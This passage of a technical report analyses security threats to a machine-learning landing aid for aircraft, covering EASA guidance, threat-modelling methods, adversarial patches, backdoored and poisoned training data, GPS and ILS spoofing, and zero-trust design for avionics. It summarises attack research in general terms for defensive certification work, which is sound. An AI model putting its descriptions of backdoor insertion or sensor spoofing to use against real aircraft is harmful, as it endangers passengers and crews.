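For IS-01, EASA suggests considering evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks, and refers applicants to a 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on securing machine-learning algorithms. This starting list doesn't mention bypassing, for example, so a team that checks only these three attacks would miss the laser and the false ILS signal. For IS-02, EASA expects controls specific to machine learning on top of the usual ones.

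As an example for IS-03, EASA proposes using STRIP to check for poisoning before the model enters service. STRIP blends an input image with several unrelated images and measures how much the model's output varies. If the output hardly changes, a trigger may be forcing it. But this works only if the input contains the trigger, which testers on the ground don't have. STRIP is also designed for networks that choose between categories, so a network that outputs a height in metres would need a different measure of variation.

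EASA acknowledges that no known protection measure works in all cases. It expects the initial protection of a machine-learning system to degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. It therefore wants designs that fail safely and securely under an unforeseen attack. The landing aid's threat list will need regular updates, and its design should still be safe if the list is incomplete.

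EASA published Proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes a wider scope that includes reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which the human may be remote or absent. The announcement mentions no change to IS-01, IS-02 or IS-03, but their wording may still differ. A team that uses these numbers in its certification plan should state which issue they come from and compare the two texts.

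### Methods for finding threats

None of the common methods covers both the aircraft and the model well. The table compares five of them.

| Method | Starting point | What it finds in the landing aid | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Each component and data link, checked for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege | Replaced model files, false video, forged bus messages | Deceptive objects on the ground; bad data from authorised people |
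| Attack trees | One harmful outcome, broken down into ways to cause it | Combined attacks and the easiest route | Any route that the team didn't think of |
| STPA-Sec | Control actions that would be unsafe | Late, missing or conflicting guidance, even when every part works | How an attacker would alter data or weights |
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of techniques used against AI systems | Poisoned downloads, extraction, probing | Data buses, phases of flight, effect on the aircraft |
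| NIST taxonomy | The learning method, the life-cycle stage and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge | A precise description of each attack on the model | The attacker's route through the aircraft |

Habler and colleagues provide a good baseline for a conventional aircraft. They list 26 capabilities that an attacker might have, from transmitting on HF radio to controlling a military satellite transmitter, and estimate which of six tiers of attacker could acquire each. They then sort known attacks with STRIDE and with an aviation version of ATT&CK, a catalogue by the research organisation MITRE that groups attackers' techniques by purpose. Several of these attacks also apply to the landing aid. In one, researchers interfered with loadable software by posing as a legitimate operator or gaining physical access, and manipulated the navigation database. The landing aid is open to the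 same attack because its model file is loaded onto the aircraft in the same way.

The baseline's assets include no camera and no trained model. Habler and colleagues also warn that some of the attacks come from conference talks without sufficient evidence, and that experts dispute one researcher's claim to have reached flight systems from a passenger seat. Some of the ratings don't transfer to a camera. For example, Habler and colleagues consider it improbable that attackers in the four weakest tiers would get close to the runway. This is reasonable for ILS spoofing, which needs a transmitter near the airport, but a camera's view also includes fields and rooftops outside the airport fence.

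STRIDE works best when the analyst includes the runway and its surroundings in the system diagram. If the diagram starts at the camera, a patterned panel violates none of the six security properties STRIDE covers. The camera records the panel accurately, the video link delivers the image intact, and the network runs as its developers built it. If the diagram shows the scene as an outside source of data, the analyst has to ask who can alter it.

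Attack trees are useful for the scoring described in the previous section. Where an attacker can choose between branches, the easiest branch sets the score for the whole tree. Where the attacker must complete several steps, the score is at least that of the hardest step. Suppose four branches lead to a false height near the ground, with these illustrative protection scores: replacing a signed file, 20; forging a bus message, 22; poisoning the training data, 17; and placing a deceptive panel, 14. The score for the tree is

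min(20, 22, 17, 14) = 14

This is just enough for the advisory version, which needs 13, and far short of the 25 needed for the autopilot version.

STPA-Sec adapts a safety method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to security. The analyst asks when a control action would be dangerous if the system omitted it, gave it, mistimed it or continued it for too long. For the autopilot version, one dangerous case is a correction based on an old position. Considering how that could happen can lead the analyst to an attack that STRIDE's usual questions about altered data might not reveal. Some post-processing software compares every pair of candidate runways in an image, so ten candidates need 45 comparisons, but 1,000 need 499,500. An attacker who fills the scene with runway-like shapes could use up the vision program's 30 milliseconds. The partition would protect the other programs, but the autopilot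 would receive its position late or not at all.

ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy make good checklists for the model itself. ATLAS follows the format of ATT&CK, but many of its cases concern online services, where an attacker can send queries from anywhere. The NIST taxonomy, set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), aims to give the field a common language. According to the OECD (2026), it covers types of learning, life-cycle stages, and attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. With these headings, a team can replace a vague entry such as "hacker fools the camera" with one it can score, such as "during operation, an attacker who has a copy of the weights and can place objects under the approach path makes the aid overstate its height".

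Differences in terminology can cause trouble when a team combines these sources. Habler and colleagues, like ATT&CK, use "evasion" to mean hiding from detection after a break-in, while EASA uses it to mean an altered input. Two engineers could each mark "evasion" as covered and leave one of the two threats unassessed.

A sensible order for the landing aid is STPA-Sec to find the dangerous outcomes, STRIDE at each stage of the life cycle, and then ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy to look for gaps. Attack trees come last because they need a list of attack routes to compare.

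### The landing aid's threat table

The table below combines the results. The "existing barriers" are those in the basic design, in which only a checksum protects the model file. The last column shows whether ordinary software security already deals with each threat.

| Stage | Entry point | Attacker's access | Effect | Existing barrier | Missing barrier | Ordinary security covers it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
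| Data collection | Reference satellite receiver | Receiver settings or recorded files | Constant height error, also present in the test set | Removal of bad samples | Second, independent position reference | No |
| Labelling | Contractor's account | Permission to edit images and labels | Backdoor that overstates height | Spot checks | Record of every edit; search for small groups of odd images | Partly |
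| Training | Pre-trained network from the internet | Control of the download | Backdoor in the finished model | Malware scan | Trusted starting weights; tests for hidden behaviour | Partly |
| Conversion | Build machine | Insider or malware | Altered weights after the last full test | Comparison with the original model | Repeat comparison on a separate machine | Yes |
| Delivery | Airline file server | Stolen password | Altered model on the aircraft | Checksum | Signature check on board | Yes |
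| Storage and disposal | Second-hand vision computer | Purchase | Private copy for extraction and probing | None | Encrypted weights; design that stays safe if they leak | Partly |
| Approach | Ground in the camera's view | Ability to place or paint objects | False height, missed runway or late output | Filter for impossible jumps; crew | Independent height check; time limit on old positions | No |
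| Approach | Video link | Wiring or a connected unit | Replayed images that hide a real descent below the path | Checksum on each image | Authenticated images with time stamps | Yes |
| Output | Data bus | Control of a connected unit | Forged position that bypasses the model | Parity bits or fixed routes | Message authentication | Yes |
| Fallback | Camera and ILS receiver | Laser and radio transmitter | Loss of the aid, then false ILS guidance | Crew monitoring | Independent check of the ILS before the switch | Partly |
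| In-service recording | Images returned for retraining | Repeated access to the scene near runways | Poisoned next version | Access control on recordings | Review of images before reuse | No |

The analyst can fill in the last column by asking whether the threat would remain if a hand-written program replaced the network. Forged bus messages, stolen passwords and replayed video would remain, and security engineers already know how to deal with them. The Aerospace Industries Association similarly expects existing processes to deal with most risks that machine learning shares with other software, such as flaws in code that handles outside input, but finds that current guidance does not protect against poisoning, extraction for reverse engineering or bypassing.

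Some threats fall on both sides of this line. Access controls can stop a stranger from editing labels, but not a contractor who has permission to edit them. The deceptive panel also falls on both sides, although the table lists it as "No". A convincing false runway could mislead a hand-written program, and perhaps a pilot. A pattern that looks meaningless to people but adds 10 metres to the height is mainly a danger for learned models, and the crew would have no reason to suspect it.

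Even where ordinary security covers the threat, the effects may be harder to notice than in conventional code. A careless change to conventional code often makes the program crash or fail a self-test. A model with altered weights still performs the same number of multiplications in the same time and produces a position in the correct format, so the vision computer can report normal status while the height is wrong.

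## Judging which attacks are practicable

The protection scores in the landing aid's attack tree are illustrative. To justify real scores, an analyst needs to know which attacks somebody has carried out, with what access and on what equipment. An attack that works on a stored photograph may fail against a moving aircraft in changing light. Digital experiments are therefore weaker evidence than simulations of a whole aircraft, which are weaker evidence than tests with real hardware on the ground or in flight. Nobody appears to have published a flight test of an attack on a network that estimates an aircraft's position from its view of a runway.

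### Altered camera images

*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (Li, Angelov and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the landing aid. The network takes a runway image and estimates distance along the track, vertical and lateral path angles, yaw, pitch and roll. The paper applies seven standard attack methods to 2,221 synthetic images and 103 photographs from real landings. All the attacks were digital, and the attacker could change any pixel.

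The paper mainly proposes a defence, in which the network trains on clean and altered images together. Under attack, the defended network's average error rose from 19.5% to 21.4% on the synthetic images and from 26.3% to 29.0% on the real ones, while the undefended networks got considerably worse. However, Li and colleagues used the same attack algorithm to make the training and test images, so the results are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an unfamiliar attack. The 26.3% average error on real images without an attack is also far too large for landing.

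The images come from LARD, an open collection of runway pictures. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which extends the collection, cites this study alongside many papers on detection, navigation and verification. Attacks on runway networks seem to be a small part of the field.

The error in an estimate from one image doesn't show where the aircraft will go, because the controller reacts to each estimate and that changes the next image. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, simulated this loop for an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A flight simulator supplied runway images, which software shrank to 8 by 16 pixels. A network estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple controller steered. The attacker knew the network's weights and could change each pixel value by up to 0.021, which is about five of 255 grey levels if the full scale is 1. In the run that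 Rober and colleagues show, the aircraft left the runway. An earlier simulation, *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), also found image disturbances that guided a taxiing aircraft off the runway.

Both simulations support the claim that small image changes can steer an aircraft. They don't show how large the effect would be on approach, where the camera image has far more pixels and the aircraft moves about 14 times faster. They also assume that the attacker already has access to the video link or the preprocessing software. Such an attacker could replace the whole image, so the main benefit of small changes is that they are harder to notice.

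An attack is harder to hide when the aircraft has other sensors. In *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023), the attacker had to falsify a simulated drone's camera images and other sensor data consistently to evade its anomaly detector. For the landing aid, an attacker who controls only the video link would still have to avoid contradicting the radio altimeter's readings.

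### Printed patterns

An attacker outside the aircraft has to put an object in the camera's view. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tests how well this works from the air, using vehicles seen from almost directly above rather than runways. The researchers designed roof decals to make a vehicle disappear from a network's output, using only colours that their own printer could reproduce. They gave the attacker full knowledge of two networks and also measured how well the decals worked against others.

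In simulation, the decals had modest effects, reducing object detectors' performance by at most 2.6 percentage points more than an optimised control of the same size did. Most of the raw success against detectors came from having an object on the roof, whatever its pattern. A test of the landing aid should therefore include a plain panel of the same size, or testers may credit the pattern with an effect any large object would have.

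Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect from real printed decals. Their upper limit for the success rate was 0.133, above the 0.121 predicted by simulation, so the test can't rule out that the decals work as predicted. About twenty independent trials without a success would give a similar limit. Shrestha and colleagues also summarise earlier physical tests, which had conflicting results. Du and colleagues found that patches on and near cars worked against an overhead detector. Hartnett and colleagues found such attacks much harder than earlier work had suggested, and Woo and Lee reported a large gap between digital and physical results.

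Fine detail is one reason for that gap, because a distant camera blurs it away. The landing aid's shallow view makes this worse. Take a camera with a 60° field of view and 2,448 pixels across. At 500 metres, each pixel covers about 21 centimetres, so a panel 10 metres wide fills about 47 pixels. If the panel lies flat near the touchdown point, the camera sees it at an angle of only three degrees, and its apparent height is

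10 m × sin 3° ≈ 0.52 m

or between two and three pixels. An elaborate pattern cannot survive in three rows of pixels. An upright board would keep its full height, but airports restrict tall objects near runway ends. A false runway made of long painted lines needs little detail, so it may be the more realistic threat. (A panel further out under the approach path appears less flattened, but the aircraft soon passes over it.)

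The attacker also needs control over the direction of the error. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) distinguishes attacks that push a network's output as far as possible from the truth from targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen output. With the first type, the attacker has no control over the result and may even improve the network's performance. To make the landing aid overstate its height by a steady 10 metres, without a jump that post-processing would discard, the attacker needs a targeted attack. The paper presents a targeted attack on a small drone's network that assumes the attacker knows the weights. It also cites physical experiments in which Nemcovsky and colleagues used patches against visual odometry, a method of tracking movement from successive images. Physical attacks on camera-based position estimates are possible in some settings, but no runway test shows how well they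 work against a camera on an airliner.

### Learned collision avoidance

Collision-avoidance networks have only a few inputs, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, so researchers can search them for weaknesses much more thoroughly than they can an image network. Most of the networks they attack are compressed versions of ACAS X, a family of systems that score every possible instruction to the pilot and issue the highest-scoring one. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) warns that a wrong instruction could send a pilot towards the other aircraft. It also describes two widely used examples of these networks, HCAS and VCAS, as open-source proofs of concept inspired by early ACAS X prototypes, so an attack on them is not an attack on equipment in service.

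Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (*ReLUSyn*, 2021) searched for the smallest input changes that would alter a network's output without triggering an alarm. They assumed an attacker who knew all the weights but could change only the inputs. In digital experiments, they found about 20 successful attacks on HCAS in under 40 seconds and about 40 on a version of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in under two hours.

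A changed instruction may not cause a collision. In *DeepSafe* (2017), researchers showed such cases from one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks to experts on the system. The experts confirmed that the errors were real but considered them border cases of little importance. A count of successful attacks is therefore a poor guide to severity. The analyst also needs to know whether the attacks bring the aircraft too close to another one.

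*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) tests simulated drones that had learned by trial and error to keep apart. An adversary falsified a fraction *R* of their observations. Drones using the ordinary policy had almost no near collisions up to *R* ≈ 0.25, but beyond that the number rose steeply, to about 18 per simulation run at *R* = 0.95. A policy trained against false observations kept the drones farther apart at every level of attack and did as well as the ordinary policy when there was no attack.

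An *R* of 0.25 is not a safe limit for real spoofing, because the simulation falsifies each observation independently. At that setting, the probability that ten successive observations are all false is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. A real spoofer can falsify every observation for several minutes, as the paper acknowledges. The adversary in such experiments may also know more than a real one would. For example, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes a method by Zongo and colleagues that calculates the most harmful false observation from the policy's own estimate of its performance.

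### Poisoned training data

Researchers have done much less work on poisoned aviation models. Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, put a backdoor in a network that recognises landing pads. They filmed pads from a drone, extracted more than 5,000 images and used 60% of them for training. They added a small chessboard pattern to 30% of the training images and gave those images wrong labels. The network correctly classified 96.4% of clean test images but only 73.3% of those with the pattern.

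The first figure matters because a customer who tested only clean images would probably accept the network. The second is less impressive as the result of a deliberate attack, since the network was still right about three times in four. The paper doesn't report how a cleanly trained network performed on images with the same pattern, so some of the drop may come from the pattern covering part of the pad.

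The experiment gave the attacker very generous access, to 30 per cent of the training set. That is about 900 images here, but it would be 300,000 in a set of one million, and a contractor who mislabelled that many would probably be caught. Ahmari and colleagues did not report smaller fractions, so their result doesn't show how few images an attacker needs. They inserted the patterns digitally and tested only on stored images. Their network also sorted images into categories, whereas the landing aid estimates a height.

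### False radio signals

The evidence for false radio signals is much stronger, because it includes disruption to real flights. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (November 2026) describes satellite-navigation spoofing around Dallas in 2022 that delayed more than 230 departures. Pilots had to rely on ground-based navigation and radar guidance. That same year, jamming at Denver reduced navigation accuracy and affected onboard safety systems. In 2012, a truck driver passing Newark Airport accidentally disrupted a system there that tracks departing aircraft.

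The problem is now routine in some regions. GAO lists the Baltic, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia as hotspots. *Senator warns FAA over insecure air traffic control links* reports that Estonia and Finland blame Russia for jamming in their region, which Moscow denies.

AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* reports that a Beech C90 air ambulance crashed in New Mexico on 14 May 2026 during US military GPS jamming, killing all four people on board. The crew had reported losing GPS and asked controllers for headings. A controller requested an end to the jamming before the aircraft was cleared for a visual approach. Investigators have not determined a probable cause, so the accident is not yet evidence that jamming can bring down an aircraft.

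The main evidence on attacks against the instrument landing system (ILS) comes from the laboratory. In 2019, Sathaye and colleagues at Northeastern University used software-defined radios to control the deviation shown by aviation-grade ILS receivers. In a flight simulator, their false signals made automatic landings touch down between 18 and more than 50 metres off target.

Collision-avoidance equipment is also vulnerable to false signals. Aircraft broadcast their position over ADS-B without encryption or authentication, and Ghazanfari and colleagues list ghost aircraft, false identities and floods of messages among the resulting threats. They also say that false transponder signals can trigger unnecessary avoidance instructions. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that researchers had exploited such flaws in a laboratory, but it considered an attack outside the laboratory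 unlikely because it needs very specific conditions. A learned collision-avoidance policy would be exposed to the same signals. An attacker who can fake an aircraft doesn't need to find a weakness in the neural network, since a correct response to the fake aircraft may be enough to cause harm.

A camera-based landing aid reads none of these signals in flight, but two rows of its threat table still involve them. A satellite receiver supplies the true positions for the aid's training images, and the autopilot may fall back on the ILS when the camera fails.

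In its September 2026 report, GAO found that the FAA had identified the threats from spoofing and jamming but had not completed the assessments needed to deal with them. Seven of the eight systems GAO examined lacked a completed formal risk assessment, according to AVweb. The FAA also has no defined way to detect all such threats in real time, so GAO says the agency can investigate incidents only after someone reports them. FAA officials told GAO that budget constraints were a key reason. The text messages that controllers and pilots exchange are also vulnerable, and an attacker could send a false message canceling a clearance. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations.

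In their risk assessment, the landing aid's developers therefore shouldn't count on a timely warning from the ground. Better data may come from an EASA research project that will simulate attacks on aircraft and ground systems that depend on external signals.

### The record of real attacks

Disrupting a signal outside the aircraft and breaking into the avionics are different kinds of attack, with different records of real events. Kaspersky's *Faults in digital avionics systems threaten flight safety* (2025) found no public report of a confirmed cyberattack on the avionics of large airliners. That finding excludes satellite navigation, ADS-B and the ACARS text-message system. In July 2026, GAO knew of no successful attack, and no confirmed case seems to have emerged since.

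Kaspersky also found no public reports of vulnerabilities in these systems, but this isn't true of smaller aircraft. Trend Micro's *DHS Warning* describes a weakness in the CAN bus of small planes. Someone with physical access can attach a device that injects false data, which makes the instruments give incorrect readings. Drones are more exposed. In Help Net Security's interview *Aviation cyber risk sits on the ground*, the head of the security firm Cyviation describes a flaw his team disclosed in April 2026 in PX4, a widely used drone autopilot. PX4 doesn't require signed commands by default, so an attacker on its network can fly the drone.

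Accidental faults suggest what an attack could do. Kaspersky reports that in April 2015 American Airlines distributed a new airport chart to its pilots' tablets with the same name and index number as the old one. The duplicate crashed the chart application and delayed 74 flights at several airports. A harmful model file could likewise reach many aircraft through an airline's normal distribution system before anyone noticed.

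Trained pilots can miss a wrong number in a plausible format. In 2004, a laptop application silently replaced a cargo Boeing 747's take-off weight with the figure from its previous flight. The crew did not carry out the required check of the results, and all seven people on board died when the aircraft crashed on take-off. The team should therefore test whether crews notice a false height before it relies on their cross-check.

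Confirmed attacks have mostly hit ground systems. ESET reports that ransomware disabled passenger-processing software from Collins Aerospace in September 2025 and disrupted airports around the world. Collins also makes avionics, but the reported damage was to check-in and boarding. Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight* lists weaknesses in reported incidents, including poor patching, default passwords and badly separated networks. These common weaknesses could let an intruder reach a file server or a build machine.

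The clean record for aircraft may partly reflect a lack of monitoring. The head of Cyviation, which sells such monitoring, says most operators can't verify the origin and integrity of the data they load, or reconstruct afterwards what they loaded. If he is right, an altered file could cause a fault that the airline records as an ordinary failure.

### How AI changes the assumed attacker

A threat score depends partly on how much skill and time an attack needs, and AI is reducing both for attacks on computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on simulated company networks, where a model has to move from one machine to the next.

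If no defenders respond during a test intrusion, a model's success is weaker evidence of how it would fare against a company with an alert security team. But automation can make repeated attempts cheap. If one attempt cost $200 (an assumed figure), attempts against 50 suppliers would cost $10,000.

Tests of this kind apply most directly to the companies that build, store and deliver the landing aid's model. These companies use office networks, user accounts and ordinary servers, where an intruder can work for weeks. An aircraft in flight has few outside connections, and much of its equipment communicates over specialised buses. Success on a simulated office network does not show how well an attacking model would perform against partitions, data loaders or avionics buses. However, an attacker may not need to attack these if the airline itself loads the altered file.

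This affects the illustrative scores for the signed model file, which earned 8 points for preparation, 5 for the window of opportunity and 7 for execution. Suppose the signing key is on an ordinary company server, and AI lowers preparation to 6 and execution to 4. The total falls from 20 to

6 + 5 + 4 = 15

This score still meets the 13 points needed for the advisory version, but the margin has shrunk from seven points to two. The score would fall less for a key kept in separate hardware that requires two people's approval. The team should also record which AI capabilities it assumed, so it can revise the score when models improve.

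AI helps much less with attacks that require someone to be in a particular place. It can help design a deceptive pattern, and Ghazanfari and colleagues warn of cloned controller voices on the radio. But someone still has to put up the board under the approach path or bring a transmitter within range. The analyst should therefore reduce the scores for network intrusion more than those for physical deception.

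### Evidence for the landing aid's threats

In the table below, "strong" means someone has shown the attack's main step on real equipment. "Weak" means the evidence comes from stored data, simulation or a noticeably different target. "None" means no aviation experiment described here tests the threat.

| Threat | Closest evidence | Setting | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference positions in the training data | Satellite spoofing produces false positions, but nobody has carried them through to a trained model | In service, for the spoofing only | None |
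| Backdoor added during labelling | Ahmari and colleagues, with 30% of training images altered | Digital | Weak |
| Backdoor in a downloaded network | No aviation test | None | None |
| Altered weights on the build machine | Real intrusions into ground systems; no reported change to a model | Ground | Weak |
| Altered file on the airline server | The same intrusions; no reported change to loadable software | Ground | Weak |
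| Private copy from a second-hand computer | Researchers have bought avionics; attacks by Rober and colleagues show what known weights allow | Ground; simulated flight | Weak |
| Deceptive object in the camera's view | Printed patches, with conflicting results on vehicles | Digital and physical | Weak |
| Altered images on the video link | Rober and colleagues, taxiing aircraft | Simulated | Weak |
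| Forged position on the data bus | False data on a small plane's CAN bus, with physical access | Ground | Strong for CAN |
| Dazzled camera, then false ILS guidance | ILS receivers accept false signals; nobody has tested the combination | Ground; simulated flight | Strong for the ILS step |
| Poisoned recordings used for retraining | No aviation test | None | None |

"None" should not automatically earn a high protection score. Training makes a network reproduce a constant error in its reference positions, so the team should treat that threat as practicable without waiting for an experiment. The deceptive panel is more uncertain. Shrestha and colleagues' failed physical test does not justify raising the panel's illustrative score above 14, because their data can't exclude the predicted effect and other researchers have seen patches work. The developers could settle the question for their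 own aid by photographing large panels and painted lines from an aircraft on approach, then running the images through the network on the ground.

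## Applying zero-trust principles to aircraft networks

Forged position messages and replayed video both threaten the landing aid because units on board trust data on the basis that it arrives over an internal wire. Zero trust removes that assumption. The idea was developed in office networks, and its standard description is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which the US standards institute NIST published as SP 800-207. It is intended for security architects of civilian government networks, so an avionics designer has to adapt it to aircraft.

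### The office model

A traditional office network has a firewall at its edge, and anyone who logs in behind it can reach many machines. An intruder who gets past the firewall can therefore move from one machine to the next, which security engineers call lateral movement. Gambo and Almulhem (2025), in a review also titled *Zero Trust Architecture*, trace early objections to this design back to the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs in the early 2000s. John Kindervag, an analyst at Forrester, set out the principle under the name "zero trust" in 2010.

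Under zero trust, designers assume that an attacker is already inside the network. Every request to use a resource passes through two components. The policy decision point decides whether to allow the request, and the policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection. For example, when the contractor who labels runway images for the landing aid opens a batch, the enforcement point in front of the image store holds the request. The decision point checks the contractor's identity, the state of the laptop and whether the batch belongs to the contractor's current task. If these checks pass, it lets the contractor edit only that batch.

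The area behind the enforcement point is an implicit trust zone, where everything is trusted equally. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport boarding area, where passengers and staff mix freely after passing the security checkpoint. An enforcement point can't control what happens behind it, so designers place it as close as possible to the resource to keep the zone small.

The landing aid's developers can use this model almost unchanged for their image store, build machines and signing server, which are ordinary office systems. They need to protect the decision point especially carefully. UA.News' *Reported breach of Cloud One draws attention to zero trust* describes a possible breach, unconfirmed by the Pentagon, of a US Air Force cloud platform built on zero-trust principles. According to one source, the attackers exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane, which manages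 the rest of the platform. Someone who controls the control plane may be able to grant themselves access, and the enforcement points will then let them through.

### The seven tenets on board

An aircraft network's designers make most access decisions years before the flight. For example, they write into a configuration table that the vision program may send its position to the display. The design process is in effect the decision point. In flight, the operating system and the AFDX switches act as enforcement points. The operating system blocks any memory access outside the table, and a switch drops messages from a unit that has no virtual link for them. An attacker who wants different rules would attack the tool that generates the table, so that tool needs the same protection as the decision point in an office network.

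Rose and colleagues list seven tenets, which they call an ideal goal that a given design may not fully meet.

| Tenet | In the landing aid | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every data source and service as a resource | Camera, model file, each partition, data loader, position message | Yes |
| Secure all communication, wherever it starts | Proof of origin on internal buses; secrecy seldom matters | Mostly |
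| Grant access per session, with least privilege | Fixed, narrow permissions in flight; real sessions only for maintenance | Least privilege does; sessions mostly don't |
| Decide access by dynamic policy | A few approved modes, such as "parked" and "in flight" | Barely |
| Monitor the integrity of all assets | Checks at power-up and health reports in flight; repairs on the ground | Partly |
| Authenticate and authorise before each access, and keep re-evaluating | A check on each message; no repeated log-ins | Partly |
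| Collect data and use it to improve security | Logs that engineers analyse after landing | On the ground only |

Dynamic policy is the zero-trust principle that fits aircraft worst, because a certification authority approves specific behaviour, and rules that the system rewrites in flight would be very hard to test. A small set of approved modes is more realistic. For example, the vision computer might open its maintenance port only when a sensor reports weight on the wheels. An attacker who can forge that signal could open the port in the air, so the signal needs protection too.

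The designers can shrink the trust zone in steps. If the only checkpoint is the gateway to the cabin, the zone is the whole aircraft control domain. Fixed virtual links narrow it to the units that need to communicate, and proof of origin on each message narrows it to the sending program. Inside the vision partition, the preprocessing, neural network and post-processing still trust one another. The designers could give each its own partition, but this would require extra copying and processor time.

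### Why the office version fails in flight

The decision point in an office network usually consults a central identity server. An aircraft over the ocean may lose its satellite link, and a landing aid that needed an answer from the ground would then fail. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Why cybersecurity is becoming a core requirement in military embedded systems* explains that a fighter cannot rely on such a service, so engineers build the checks into the onboard hardware and software. The rules and keys must therefore be on board before departure, and the airline cannot withdraw a stolen key until it next has contact with the aircraft. If the server were moved on board, its failure would disable everything that depends on it, so it would need the DAL of the most critical function it serves.

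Timing is just as difficult, because the landing aid has only 50 milliseconds between images. *A Review of Zero Trust Architecture* (2026), which covers aviation's communication, navigation and surveillance systems, cites a web-based biometric access system that responds in about 120 milliseconds. Two more images would arrive before it responded. Avionics engineers also have to design for the slowest possible response, which may take far longer than the typical one. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute researchers rethink cybersecurity for modern defense*, researcher Alberts warns that systems with precise timing needs could suffer performance problems serious enough to cause mission failure. The article adds that controls suitable for a parked aircraft may be too slow or restrictive in flight, which is a good reason to write separate rules for the two.

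Avionics may serve for decades, while office computers last a few years. An old display unit may lack the memory or processing power for cryptography, and changing it requires new approval. Ships have the same difficulty. A US Coast Guard official quoted in UA.News' *Pentagon names 2030 as target for cyber protection of weapons* says that certifying gun systems takes 15 years and that some hardware changes require opening the hull. Cryptographic methods may also weaken during an aircraft's life, so designers need a way to replace them.

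The older aircraft buses have no field for proof of origin, so designers have to put it in space meant for data. Some aircraft functions must also keep working regardless of the result of an access check, whereas an office employee who fails one can call the help desk.

### When a check fails

Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Establishes Zero Trust Portfolio Management Office* describes networks in which anything that fails must shut down or isolate itself. If an aircraft followed this office-network rule, a security check could cause an accident.

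By contrast, the Department of War's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology* (November 2025) observes that operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment, commonly puts availability and safety ahead of confidentiality and integrity. That order doesn't suit the landing aid either, because giving a wrong height can be worse than giving none.

A simple comparison helps. Let *q* be the probability that data which fails a check is actually harmful, *H*ᵤ the harm from using harmful data, and *H*ₗ the harm from losing the function. Blocking is the better choice if

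*q* × *H*ᵤ > *H*ₗ

Losing an advisory display does little harm, so the aid should block even when *q* is small. If a flight-control computer has only one source of airspeed, losing it may be as harmful as using false data. In that case, blocking gains nothing, and the designers need a second source. The formula's weakness is that nobody can measure *q* for a deliberate attack. An attacker may also make a check fail on purpose, as with the height monitor, so the security and safety teams should decide on the response together.

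Electrical noise matters here as well. Suppose it corrupts one position message in 300,000 (an illustrative figure). The aid sends 72,000 an hour, so an autopilot that dropped the aid after a single failed check would do so about every four hours. If the autopilot discards each bad message but drops the aid only after three in a row, the rate falls to roughly

72,000 × (1/300,000)³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour

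This adds a delay of up to 150 milliseconds, during which the aircraft descends about half a metre. The figure also holds only if errors are independent, but a loose connector can corrupt many messages in a row.

For the landing aid, the responses might look like this:

| Situation | Check that fails | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Parked, new model file | Signature | Refuse the file and keep the old model |
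| Advisory version, in flight | Message origin | Remove the position and show a warning flag |
| Autopilot version, above 60 metres | Message origin | Disconnect the aid, alert the crew and go around unless another approved source is available |
| Autopilot version, below 60 metres | Message origin | Steady the aircraft on inertial data and begin a go-around |

The last row is the hardest to justify because the team would have to demonstrate that the inertial data is good enough for several seconds and that a go-around works without the aid.

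### How much zero trust an aircraft needs

Green Hills Software's *Zero Trust for Military Avionics* argues for applying only a small subset of the 30 high-level functions in CISA's zero-trust model, because Green Hills considers many of them irrelevant to avionics. Pilots don't log in, so avionics don't need multi-factor authentication or analysis of user behaviour. Avionics computers have no open network ports unless a designer adds them, and their programs, processors and communication paths rarely change.

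Green Hills sells a separation kernel, a minimal operating-system core that isolates data, contains faults, controls the flow of information, and clears memory and other resources before another program uses them. Networking and file-system code runs outside the core with fewer privileges. A file lists the approved programs and the paths between them, and nothing can change it during execution. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Zero trust for military avionics*, the company notes that a computer can still switch between several approved configurations, for example after a component fails. Green Hills offers authenticated loading and optional audit logs, but leaves the analysis of those logs to other systems.

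Much of this is persuasive, because fewer checks mean less code to certify and more predictable timing. The company says that nobody has reported a vulnerability in its product family in over 20 years, but this is weak evidence against flaws that nobody has found or disclosed. The claim of "no users" also leaves out the technician with a data loader and the pilot whose tablet sends a new route.

The opposing view is that engineers should verify hardware, software and communications throughout a mission, so that they can contain an intrusion while the rest of the platform keeps working. Steve Edwards of Curtiss-Wright Defense Solutions, which also sells embedded computers, told Military & Aerospace Electronics that zero trust is "less mature in the embedded world", but that signed software and continuous monitoring are already widely used. The most useful part of the case is his warning that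 an attacker who compromises one supplier's build system or shared library can reach many products. A fixed list of approved programs does not protect against a program that was compromised before it was added.

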